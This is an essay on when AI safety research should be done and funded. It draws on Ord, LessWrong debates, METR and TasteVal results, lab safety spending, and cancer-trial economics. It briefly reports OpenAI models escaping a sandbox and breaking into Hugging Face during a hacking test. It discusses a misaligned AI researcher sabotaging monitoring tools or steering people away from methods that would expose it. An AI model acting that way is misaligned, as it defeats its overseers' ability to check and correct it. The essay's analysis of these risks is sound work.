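In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should do work that reduces the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. His main reason for waiting was nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that another kind mattered more, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less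 than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because later researchers would have better tools.

Other work is worth more when it comes early. Ord's examples include correcting a field's direction, training people and building a movement, and he thought some of this could plausibly produce ten times as much value. He also gave a reason to start some direct research early. It may have many stages that must be done in order, so hiring more people later can't make up the lost time. He was least certain of this, since the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

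Ord was writing about a risk he expected to be 25 to 35 years away. Frontier labs' models already show some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers, so nearsightedness is now a weaker reason to put off research on those models. It is still a good reason to put off detailed work on systems that nobody has designed. The argument about better tools has become stronger, because the tools may soon include AI researchers. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should shape the whole portfolio of work. A funder who takes that advice would not base every grant on the assumption that AI researchers will arrive in two years.

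### Can unfinished research direct AI researchers?

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov argued that slow research can be valuable even if people have no hope of finishing it. If people have a half-developed theory, they can direct AI researchers to work on it and rely less on the AIs' own judgment about which directions deserve effort. Nesov was thinking mainly of agent foundations, which might take people decades to make practical.

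The argument supports small early investments better than starting whole projects. In the example, the finished result is worth about 35.5 today if AI researchers deliver it in year four. Spending 1 now to set out the problem clearly is worthwhile if it raises their chance of success by about 3 percentage points. A lab with the 20% displacement hazard would need an increase of about 6 points, or about 19 if it also captured only a third of the benefit.

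One commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, replied that short timelines probably make such research ten times less useful. If spending 1 would otherwise have raised the chance of success by 20 points, it would now raise it by 2 points. That gain is worth about 0.7, less than the 1 spent, so the money is better spent elsewhere. The factor of ten is a guess, but there are reasons to discount the research. Work on theory takes time away from monitoring existing models and from policy. The theory may also be wrong, in which case giving it to AI researchers could entrench the mistake. This is a real danger for agent foundations, whose best-known advocate, according to Ngo, has given up on it. A funder could reduce the danger by paying first for work that tests whether an approach can succeed.

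Nikola Jurkovic raised a different problem, which is that AI researchers will pursue a direction only if the people in charge of them choose it. If lab leaders don't respect a line of research, preparing for it will probably be wasted effort. Jurkovic concluded that researchers should concentrate on credibility and on a widely accepted account of how their work would reduce risk. John Wentworth thought this overstated the importance of lab leaders. He argued that no lab had much of a lead, and that if even one kept selling access to its best models, outsiders could use them for any research they liked.

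Wentworth has turned out to be right about some research. The two people who verified the xv6 kernel did it with Claude subscriptions and cloud machines. But other commenters pointed out that labs control most of the computing power and might stop selling their best models once these became too dangerous or too profitable to share. Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic has since told investors it has postponed launches and restricted early access to models while its safety measures caught up. Outsiders can therefore do theory and proofs on their own, but research that needs large experiments or the newest models still depends on a lab. If a lab discounts research that pays off late when assigning its staff, it has the same reason to do so when assigning its AI researchers.

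### How good are AI researchers so far?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check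 the conclusion.

AI that speeds up all research also brings the danger closer. Suppose it doubled the pace of both safety and capability research. The eight-year project would take four years, but a danger due in year five would arrive after two and a half, so the result would still come too late. As Lucas Teixeira argued in reply to Wentworth, the outcome depends on how fast safety research moves relative to capability research, and METR's estimate covers only capability. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If that is even roughly right, little slow research that people start now and finish without AI will be ready in time.

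Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether models can plan research, not just write the code for it. On eight AI research tasks, the model under test described an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to choose the next experiment. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

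Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, an outsider who gets a model 90 days after the lab does has about half the lab's efficiency. Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, so the newest models mainly reach good results sooner.

The tasks suit AI because each has a clear score that takes minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tried were roughly half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no components that were structurally new to the literature, but the human experts' submissions had none either.

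Other tests suggest that models are worse at choosing a problem worth solving, which TasteVal doesn't test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI proposals with what researchers went on to publish, and found that they matched in broad direction but differed widely in concrete approach. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

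Both *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* treat human choices as the right answer, so they would penalise a model with better judgment than people. For now, though, the results support a modest version of Nesov's argument, in which people prepare for AI researchers by choosing and framing problems and leave most of the experiments until later. It may be difficult to tell when to start those experiments, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

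### Gan's case for learning early

The opening example ignored what happens before a result arrives. Gan's model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* includes it. A regulator divides one lab's computing power among capability research, safety research and customers during an 18-month takeoff. In simplified form, the hazard in any month is

hazard = *D* × e^(−*S*)

where *D* is the danger without any safety knowledge, which depends on how capable the models are and how fast they are improving, and *S* is the safety knowledge built up so far. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard in every later month but does nothing about the months already past. The value of a new piece of knowledge is therefore proportional to the hazard still to come.

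Most of the hazard in Gan's baseline comes late. The lab takes about 15 months to get halfway to the final level of capability, and three quarters of the hazard lies beyond that point. A result that arrives a year into the takeoff still comes before almost 90% of the hazard. The stronger reason to start early is that extra computing power speeds up a lab's learning only a little. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, because it comes from work like studying models already in use. The other half grows only with the square root of safety's share of computing power. To learn twice as fast, the lab would have to raise that share from 5% to 45%.

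The table compares four schedules, all of which use half the computing power for capability research. Three include extra safety research, and each of these reduces service to customers by the same amount, about 2.1 months' worth.

| Schedule | Safety's share of computing power | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
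| One change | 25.8% for about the first year, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% by about month 15 | 51.0% |

Doing more safety research early beats spreading it evenly, partly because customers give up less when the lab has less computing power to sell and its models are weaker. But this also assumes, questionably, that learning depends on safety's share of computing power and not on the amount. The lab has four times as much computing power after a year, yet under this assumption it learns no more per month from a 5% share than it did at the start. If more chips meant faster learning, the case for going early would be weaker.

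The baseline also leaves out the main reason to wait, which is that better models could make safety research more productive. It assumes that they make capability research ten times as productive by the end of the takeoff but don't improve the productivity of safety research. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than about 3.2 times as productive over the takeoff before it could make sense to raise its share relative to customers' over time. That is a minimum, and by the same formula even a tenfold gain would fall short on the baseline's full-speed path, because productivity would only have doubled by the end of the first year, with six months left.

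The model begins when AI can already automate coding, so it doesn't directly apply to work done years earlier. By its logic, knowledge the lab had on the first day would cover all of the danger, and a result that came a few months later would cover only slightly less. Starting early is therefore most valuable for research that would otherwise come too late for the takeoff.

### Should customers or capability research pay?

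Gan also compares taking extra computing power for safety from capability research with taking it from customers. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the takeoff by about three days, which gives knowledge longer to build up. It therefore cuts 25% more hazard than a point taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will release when it finishes.

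If customers could use all of that released computing power immediately, it does less harm to take the percentage point from them now. If they could never use more than their present 45%, capability research should contribute too. The break-even customer share after the takeoff is 63.5%. This threshold is higher when customers have already given up a lot, because each further cut hurts them more.

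The answer also depends on how the lab divides its computing power at the start. When capability research already takes more than 64%, losing a percentage point slows it less, and it should contribute whatever customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan takes this as a reason to fund safety from capability research, but the figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

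As in the racing model, the hazards are assumptions. Gan also assumes that one lab is under regulation, that knowledge never goes out of date and that the danger ends with the takeoff. Gan tested the effect of making a regulator commit to fixed shares before knowing how well safety research works. That uncertainty made little difference, but not knowing whether safety work also speeds up capability research raised the chance of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points compared with an informed choice.

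### Which tasks can wait?

Code and proofs are the easiest tasks to postpone. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output there, if the code is as good as before. Jurkovic recommended delaying engineering-heavy projects until engineering took little work. A verification team could follow that advice by spending this year on specifications, which AI still writes poorly, and leaving most of the proof to next year's models.

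Construction should start sooner. AI can help design a secure data centre or a chip, but it can't do much to shorten the building work or the wait for a factory. Faster AI progress makes an early start more urgent, because it brings the danger forward without speeding up construction. Suppose a shielded building takes four years to build and the danger is five years away. If AI halves the time until the danger arrives, the building will be finished 18 months too late instead of a year early.

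AI researchers can't speed up long-running observation either. One commenter on Nesov's post drew a comparison with research on ageing, which depends on data about very slow processes. Each year of data people collect now will give AI more to work with when it takes over the research. AI safety also has slow processes, such as how people's reliance on a model changes over several years. If nobody records them now, AI researchers can't go back and record them later.

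Trust between organisations also takes time to build. METR's assessment relied on an agreement that let Anthropic redact non-public information and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so. More AI labour would speed up data analysis, which is mostly what METR used AI for, but a lab still has to decide to open its records to outsiders, and outsiders need a history of handling such access well. Ord's argument for early movement-building applies here, since an auditor that gains credibility now can use it in every later assessment.

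### Can people trust AI safety researchers?

An AI that does safety research may be misaligned, and the work would give it unusual opportunities to do harm. It could leave a flaw in a monitoring tool, or steer people away from a method that would have exposed its misalignment. One of Nesov's critics objected that the AI people want as a research assistant is not trustworthy and is becoming harder to correct as it becomes more powerful. In the worst case, people would have to solve alignment before they could trust AI to help with it.

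The problem is smaller where results are easy to check, as with formal proofs. But Baig and colleagues point out that many AI safety questions have no answer that can be used for automatic scoring. To find out whether a model is deceptive, for example, researchers have to work out what it believes and intends.

Even research with clear scores can depend on AI to check AI. Jaffe and Sherburn used an auditor based on Opus 5.5 to look for cheating, including in Opus 5.5's own runs. The auditor flagged none of that model's final submissions, and people manually confirmed the cases it flagged elsewhere. Nothing suggests the auditor missed any cheating by Opus 5.5, but a blind spot shared by the AI researcher and the auditor would be hard to notice this way.

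Checking also uses up some of the time that AI saves. In the opening example, AI researchers deliver their result in year four. If people then need four years to verify it, they can't rely on it until year eight, when they could have had a result of their own.

Methods for checking AI's work are therefore strong candidates for early funding. A lab needs them from the first day it relies on AI researchers, so it can't leave them all for those researchers to develop. That day may be close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

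## What have AI labs spent on slow safety research?

No frontier lab breaks down its published safety spending by how long the research takes to become useful, so nobody outside the labs knows how much goes to slow research. Anthropic has reported the share of its research computing power that went to safety in one week, and OpenAI once promised a fixed amount of computing power to a problem it expected to take four years.

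### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic devoted about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development to safety research between 13 and 20 July 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures, says Anthropic considers this estimate conservative because it excludes work that improves both capability and safety. The estimate also excludes the computing power that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers, which screen for misuse.

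The rule on mixed work could exclude some slow research from the safety total, such as an interpretability project that explains why a model deceives people and also shows engineers how to train a better one. Leaving out the classifiers removes a large item, all of it fast work, but the remaining 6% may still include plenty of research the company can use within weeks. The slow share could therefore be close to zero or somewhat above 6%.

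Computing power is also a poor measure of spending on much of the slow research. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model does. A lab could double its spending on theorists' salaries and shielded buildings without changing the 6% figure.

A small share of spending can still be a large sum. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which includes the week in question. If half of that paid for research and development, 6% of that half would be about $300 million for the quarter. Because spending is growing fourfold a year, the amount spent on safety could double in a year even if its share halved.

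Safety's share also depends on the total it is measured against and on what counts as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, 4% for other research and 4% for safeguard classifiers. The other research is about 6% of the company's research total, the same share as safety has at Anthropic, but only 4% of all its computing power. Counting the classifiers as safety too would raise the 4% to 8%.

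Anthropic's safety share was higher, at about 12%, for research and development done with AI. This slightly eases the worry that labs will assign their AI researchers only to capability work. But large training runs use a lot of computing power and relatively little AI labour, which may explain much of the difference.

All of these numbers come from the company and cover a single week. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures. The first evaluators have started work, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

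### Counting publications

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers that Google DeepMind had listed since 2023. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the topic was safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a publication as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one, and fitted a trend for each company.

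The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Anthropic's fall surprised Finke most, but part of it may be an error. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which the program had not searched, and Finke agreed to add them in a later version. Anthropic may also have published more about its products. The 90% confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so the results don't support a ranking.

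Another commenter objected that labs publish safety work but rarely publish research that improves their best models, which would make safety look like a larger part of their research than it is. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, which lowers safety's share of its publications. For both reasons, safety's share of a lab's publications could differ widely from its share of the lab's staff or computing power.

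The method measures slow research especially poorly. A title rarely shows when a result will be useful, and Finke's count treats a short post the same as a paper that took years. A lab that moved its safety staff from an eight-year project to a series of quick studies would probably appear to be doing more safety research.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within four years. OpenAI promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the same four years. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

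OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because it was based on the company's computing power in 2023. If OpenAI set aside a fifth of that capacity for all four years while its total capacity tripled each year, about as fast as its computing spending has grown (You), the share set aside would be below 1% by the fourth year.

| Year of the pledge | Total capacity | Set aside for superintelligence alignment | Share of total |
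|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% |

On one reading of OpenAI's announcement, the team would have received 2% of the total over the four years. OpenAI did not explain there how it would calculate the 20% or spread it over time.

The company reportedly fell short anyway. In May 2024 Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. Sutskever and Leike had resigned the week before, and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

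OpenAI described the closure differently, telling Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's members across its research to help the company meet its safety goals. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. When several US senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would keep its promise, it answered that it had always meant the 20% to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team.

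The original announcement partly supports this answer, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for superintelligence alignment, not for safety in general. Under the broader wording, a filter for a current product could count towards the 20%, and OpenAI could keep its promise without funding any slow research.

Neither account is easy to check. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and people who have just left a company after a dispute may remember it unfairly. But Vox reported the same month that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Others with similar complaints may have kept quiet until OpenAI dropped the practice. The company could have settled the matter by publishing how much computing power the team received, but it did not.

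OpenAI reorganised its safety staff several more times. John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over the alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. In October, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI. The Mission Alignment team, formed in September 2024, lasted until February 2026, when OpenAI moved its members to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. These two teams worked largely on policy and communication, so their closure is weaker evidence about OpenAI's support for technical research than the end of Superalignment. A company can also continue a team's work elsewhere after closing the team.

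### The cost of monitoring

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI quickly found computing power for safety. Some of its models had escaped their sandbox in July during a test of their hacking skills and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI got test results for Astra, an unreleased model, that were so strong that the company could not rule out a critical level of cyber risk.

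Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains models through trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. For its riskiest work, it introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing power required, and it promised not to charge customers for the increase.

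The monitoring overhead matches OpenAI's old promise of 20% only by coincidence. The promise was for a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, while the overhead is a percentage of the computing used by the monitored work. If the system covered a quarter of OpenAI's computing, it would add 5% to the company's total.

Besides monitoring, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists alignment research and the security of research environments among the areas the company was strengthening. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports more generally that the company shifted resources towards safety.

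### Does fast safety work get resources that slow work doesn't?

Competitive discounting would predict what happened at OpenAI. With the 3% discount rate and 20% displacement hazard used earlier, a result that arrives after four years keeps about 40% of its value to a lab, compared with 89% for a patient public funder. A monitor that works now keeps its full value. OpenAI also had a competitive reason to fund monitoring, because stronger safeguards could let it resume training sooner. In Gan's model, a month's delay reduces a lab's expected payoff by about 2.5%, so a safeguard that shortens a pause is valuable even to a lab that cares only about winning.

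Anthropic's plans follow the same pattern. Every dated goal in its October 2026 safety roadmap is due within nine months. Its isolated-network project was running late, but the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards before the January 2027 deadline. Anthropic compared the system with people competing for bounties to get past its biological-weapons filters. Across 24 pairings of question and filter, the system beat the best human attempt 23 times and tied once, taking a day or two instead of weeks or months.

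Fast work like this also produces results that are easier to show. For example, Anthropic could report that in August 2026 a real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions by AI agents, according to IT之家. A team working on a four-year problem has nothing similar to show after ten months, which is about how long Superalignment lasted.

But a lab without rivals might have made many of the same choices. Even a patient funder would want monitoring after a break-in at another company. Monitoring also uses a lot of computing power because one model has to read what another is doing, whereas a research team may have few experiments worth running at that scale. This can't explain why OpenAI would refuse Superalignment's requests, but it makes the shares of computing power that monitoring and Superalignment received a poor guide to how much the company valued each.

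Internal politics may have mattered as much as the payback period. In November 2023, Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Altman, who returned within days. A team led by Sutskever would probably have had trouble getting resources after that, whatever it worked on. Chips were also scarce at the time, and demand for ChatGPT was growing quickly. By 2026 OpenAI had far more computing power, so it could give some to safety research with less effect on its products.

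A lab might also put off slow research because it expects to do it later with better AI. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), a critic of the company, infers from its behaviour that Anthropic intends to build the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. If this is right, low spending today would be weak evidence of how highly Anthropic values alignment. But CA23 expects the lead to last less than a month, which would be too short for slow research unless AI had made it extraordinarily fast.

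Competition can favour safety research. Amodei writes that Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then often take an interest in the same practices. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and continued similar work, so a lab that closes a safety team can lose its staff to a rival. A lab therefore has some reason to keep researchers on slow projects if the people it wants to hire care about those projects.

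*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes stronger pressure in the other direction. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and have to keep improving their models to justify those valuations. The record shows only that labs can find resources for safety work within weeks when it solves a problem they already have, and that OpenAI apparently failed to protect a team working on a more distant problem. One broken promise isn't enough to tell how much competition contributed to that failure.

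### DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

There is less evidence about the other labs. Leaders of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team wrote in August 2024 that their team had grown by 39% the year before and by another 37% so far that year. Safety could still have become a smaller share of the company if the rest grew faster. Finke reports that safety researchers there describe more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish than those at other labs do, but this comes second-hand from personal acquaintances. The interpretability team moved away from near-complete reverse-engineering, which changed the kind of work it did but doesn't show that its budget fell.

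Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023 and moved most of its members to its generative AI group, which built chatbots and image tools. The team had worked mainly on harms from existing products, so this wasn't a cut to slow research. Meta's October 2025 job cuts are more relevant, affecting about 600 people in its AI division, including some at FAIR, its long-established research lab, but sparing the newer group building its most advanced models. But FAIR was not a safety lab, and companies cut research staff for many reasons.

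There is little evidence beyond testimony about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A former employee told The Verge in February 2026 that safety there was "a dead org". One anonymous remark, made while the company was losing staff, is not enough to show what xAI spent on safety, let alone on slow research.

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. The founders wrote that this business model left safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Investors gave the company $1 billion that September and reportedly another $2 billion the following spring.

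Having no product frees the company from product deadlines, but the displacement hazard remains because a rival could still build superintelligence first. The company also has to compete for staff, and Gross left for Meta in 2025. That November, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company might release something earlier after all, partly because people would benefit from seeing powerful AI in use. Its founding announcement covers safety and capability research together and doesn't specify how funding would be split between them, so the claim of insulation is hard to test.

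### What outside researchers cannot see

Outsiders mostly see what a lab chooses to publish, so they learn little about the projects it turned down. Fortune's report on Superalignment is unusual because it describes refused requests for computing power. Without records of such requests, researchers can't tell a lab that rejects slow projects from one whose staff never propose any.

Anthropic chose to report computing power partly because it is easier to verify than most other inputs to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Dean and Larsen describe what proper verification would involve. A company would log every job it ran, with details such as who started it, on which chips and with what data. It would then sort the jobs into capability and other work, and publish the totals as often as every two weeks.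 An outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research, so that readers could estimate how soon each might pay off.

Dean and Larsen designed this to check whether labs were slowing down, which requires different rules from measuring safety research. They count any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than the reverse, because a lab could otherwise evade a limit by relabeling its work. They also treat activities that use little computing power as negligible. Those rules are sensible for limiting the pace of capability research, but they would leave out most alignment theory and undercount much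 other safety research.

An auditor would also need to be independent, and Mills reports concern that some safety evaluators are too close to the industry and share its funders. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to detect a large shift away from capability research, but the error would be about as large as the safety share Anthropic reported.

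## Do firms in general underfund research that pays late?

Companies in other industries rarely reveal which research projects they turned down either, but cancer research is a partial exception. Doctors classify patients by organ and stage of disease, so economists can list the groups for which companies might have tested drugs, then count how often they did. Private funders clearly avoid slow projects in that field. Evidence from other industries is more mixed. Managers cut research to meet profit targets, but the average effect looks modest, and stock market investors often value distant profits highly.

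### Cancer trials

In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Budish, Roin and Williams begin by noting that US regulators had approved eight new lung cancer drugs over five years, all for patients with the most advanced form of the disease, but had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer. One of the eight, Avastin, extended life from 10.3 months to 12.3.

The economists suspected that the length of clinical trials was partly responsible. A company normally has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, which takes much more time when most patients would survive for five years anyway than when most would die within a year or two. In two prostate cancer trials published in 2011, the one for patients whose cancer had spread around the body took 3 years and was funded by a private company. The one for patients whose cancer had not spread took 18 years and was funded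 by the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency.

Budish and colleagues took their data from a registry that the institute runs to help patients find trials to join. It lists which patients each trial accepts, by type and stage of cancer. They matched trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients. A group's survival rate predicts how long a trial for it would take, even if nobody has run one.

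| Stage of disease | Alive after five years | Trials, 1973–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (returned after treatment) | Few | 17,679 |
| Metastatic (spread around the body) | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Regional (spread nearby) | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Localised (not spread) | About 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevention | Not applicable | 523 |

Across the 201 groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 8.7% fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients, or for the years of life lost to each cancer, did not weaken the pattern.

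### Quicker evidence brings more trials

Early cancers might be harder to treat with drugs, or patients might be willing to pay less for the treatments. Blood cancers provide a test of both explanations, because regulators accept surrogate endpoints for these cancers. Surrogate endpoints are intermediate measures, such as blood counts and bone marrow tests, that can show whether a drug is working long before survival figures do.

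Blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers with similar survival rates, and among blood cancers, the groups with better survival did not get fewer trials. Blood cancers did not have more trials among patients who die quickly, for whom an intermediate measure saves little time. This suggests that the overall difference did not arise just because blood cancers are easier to research, since that should have led to more trials for these patients too. The comparison could still mislead if blood cancers were easier to research only in patients who live longer.

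Society also prefers quick results, so this test alone can't show that firms avoid slow research too much. Budish and colleagues therefore compared publicly and privately funded trials. A 10-percentage-point rise in survival rates was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Public funders paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted over 20 years and had a known sponsor. The size of the difference is less certain, because about half of all trials had no recorded sponsor and public funders may have chosen long trials partly because companies had left them undone.

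The history of cancer prevention fits the same explanation. Of the six drugs or vaccines that US regulators had approved for preventing cancer, four relied on intermediate measures and two on publicly funded trials.

To estimate the harm from the delays, the economists compared improvements in cancer survival between 1973 and 2003. If survival for other cancers had improved as much as for blood cancers with the same starting survival rate, five-year survival would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, or about 1.07 extra years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, that comes to about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. This is an estimate of the harm from slow trials, which is larger than the harm from firms' excessive discounting because patients would gain from quicker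 results even if firms weighed delay as society does.

An intermediate measure can also be wrong. Levels of a protein called PSA correlate with the extent of prostate cancer, but a drug that lowers them may not help anyone live longer. Finding a reliable measure can also be slow. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, identified high blood pressure and cholesterol as major risks for heart disease. Companies could then win approval for drugs such as statins by showing that they lowered one or the other, without waiting to see whether fewer patients died. No single company had much reason to pay for Framingham, because its rivals could use the findings too. An AI lab that paid to develop an early measure of safety would face the same problem.

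### Impatience or expiring patents?

Companies may avoid long trials because they discount late profits too heavily, which Budish and colleagues call short-termism. But patents could lead even a perfectly patient company to avoid them. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before trials begin. After an 18-year trial, a company might have two years of sales before cheaper copies appeared. US law restores some of the lost time, up to five years.

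The economists' model separates the two causes into a factor for excess discounting and a factor for patents, which it multiplies together. The table below uses invented numbers for a drug that is equally useful every year. Society discounts each further year of waiting by 5%, and an impatient firm discounts it by another 5%. The table shows the present value of the firm's profitable years as a share of the present value to society of all the drug's useful years.

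| | 3-year trial | 18-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patient firm, 20-year patent | 58% | 10% |
| Impatient firm, patent that never expires | 44% | 20% |
| Impatient firm, 20-year patent | 36% | 4% |

Either cause alone would push firms towards the short trial, so counting trials can't show which is responsible, and Budish and colleagues don't claim to know. The answer matters for policy because starting the patent term when a drug goes on sale would solve only the patent problem, whereas intermediate measures and subsidies for slow research would help in both cases. Williams told Medical Xpress (2015) that the finding "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", given their incentives.

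The patent explanation is a case of competitive discounting, because the company loses value when rivals share the gain. AI labs rely less on patents and more on secrecy, so their advantage has no fixed expiry date, but a leak or an imitation could end it at any time. The effect of intermediate measures seems more likely to carry over to AI labs. But a drug company knows that patients and insurers will pay if its trial succeeds. Much AI safety research has no such customer, so earlier results might attract less private money than they did for blood cancers.

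### Profit targets

Managers may also neglect late benefits because investors judge them on the next set of profits. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly at listed companies, and interviewed 20. Asked what their company might do if it looked likely to miss its profit target near the end of a quarter, about 80% said it would cut discretionary spending, which included research and development (R&D), advertising and maintenance. About 55% said it would delay a new project even at a small cost in value, and 72% of those at technology companies said the same.

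Another question described a project that would return 16% a year to a company whose cost of capital was 12%. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still exactly meet analysts' forecasts, and at 59% if the project would make it miss them by ten cents a share. Hurdle rates above 16%, which some executives may have had, can't explain the drop. In the original survey, 34% gave the project less than an even chance, though later papers sometimes report that almost half would reject it.

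The best-known figure is that 78% of the executives who replied said they would give up value for smoother profits, with 52% willing to make a small sacrifice, 24% a moderate one and 2% a large one. All these answers concern hypothetical choices, and only 10.4% of the executives contacted replied.

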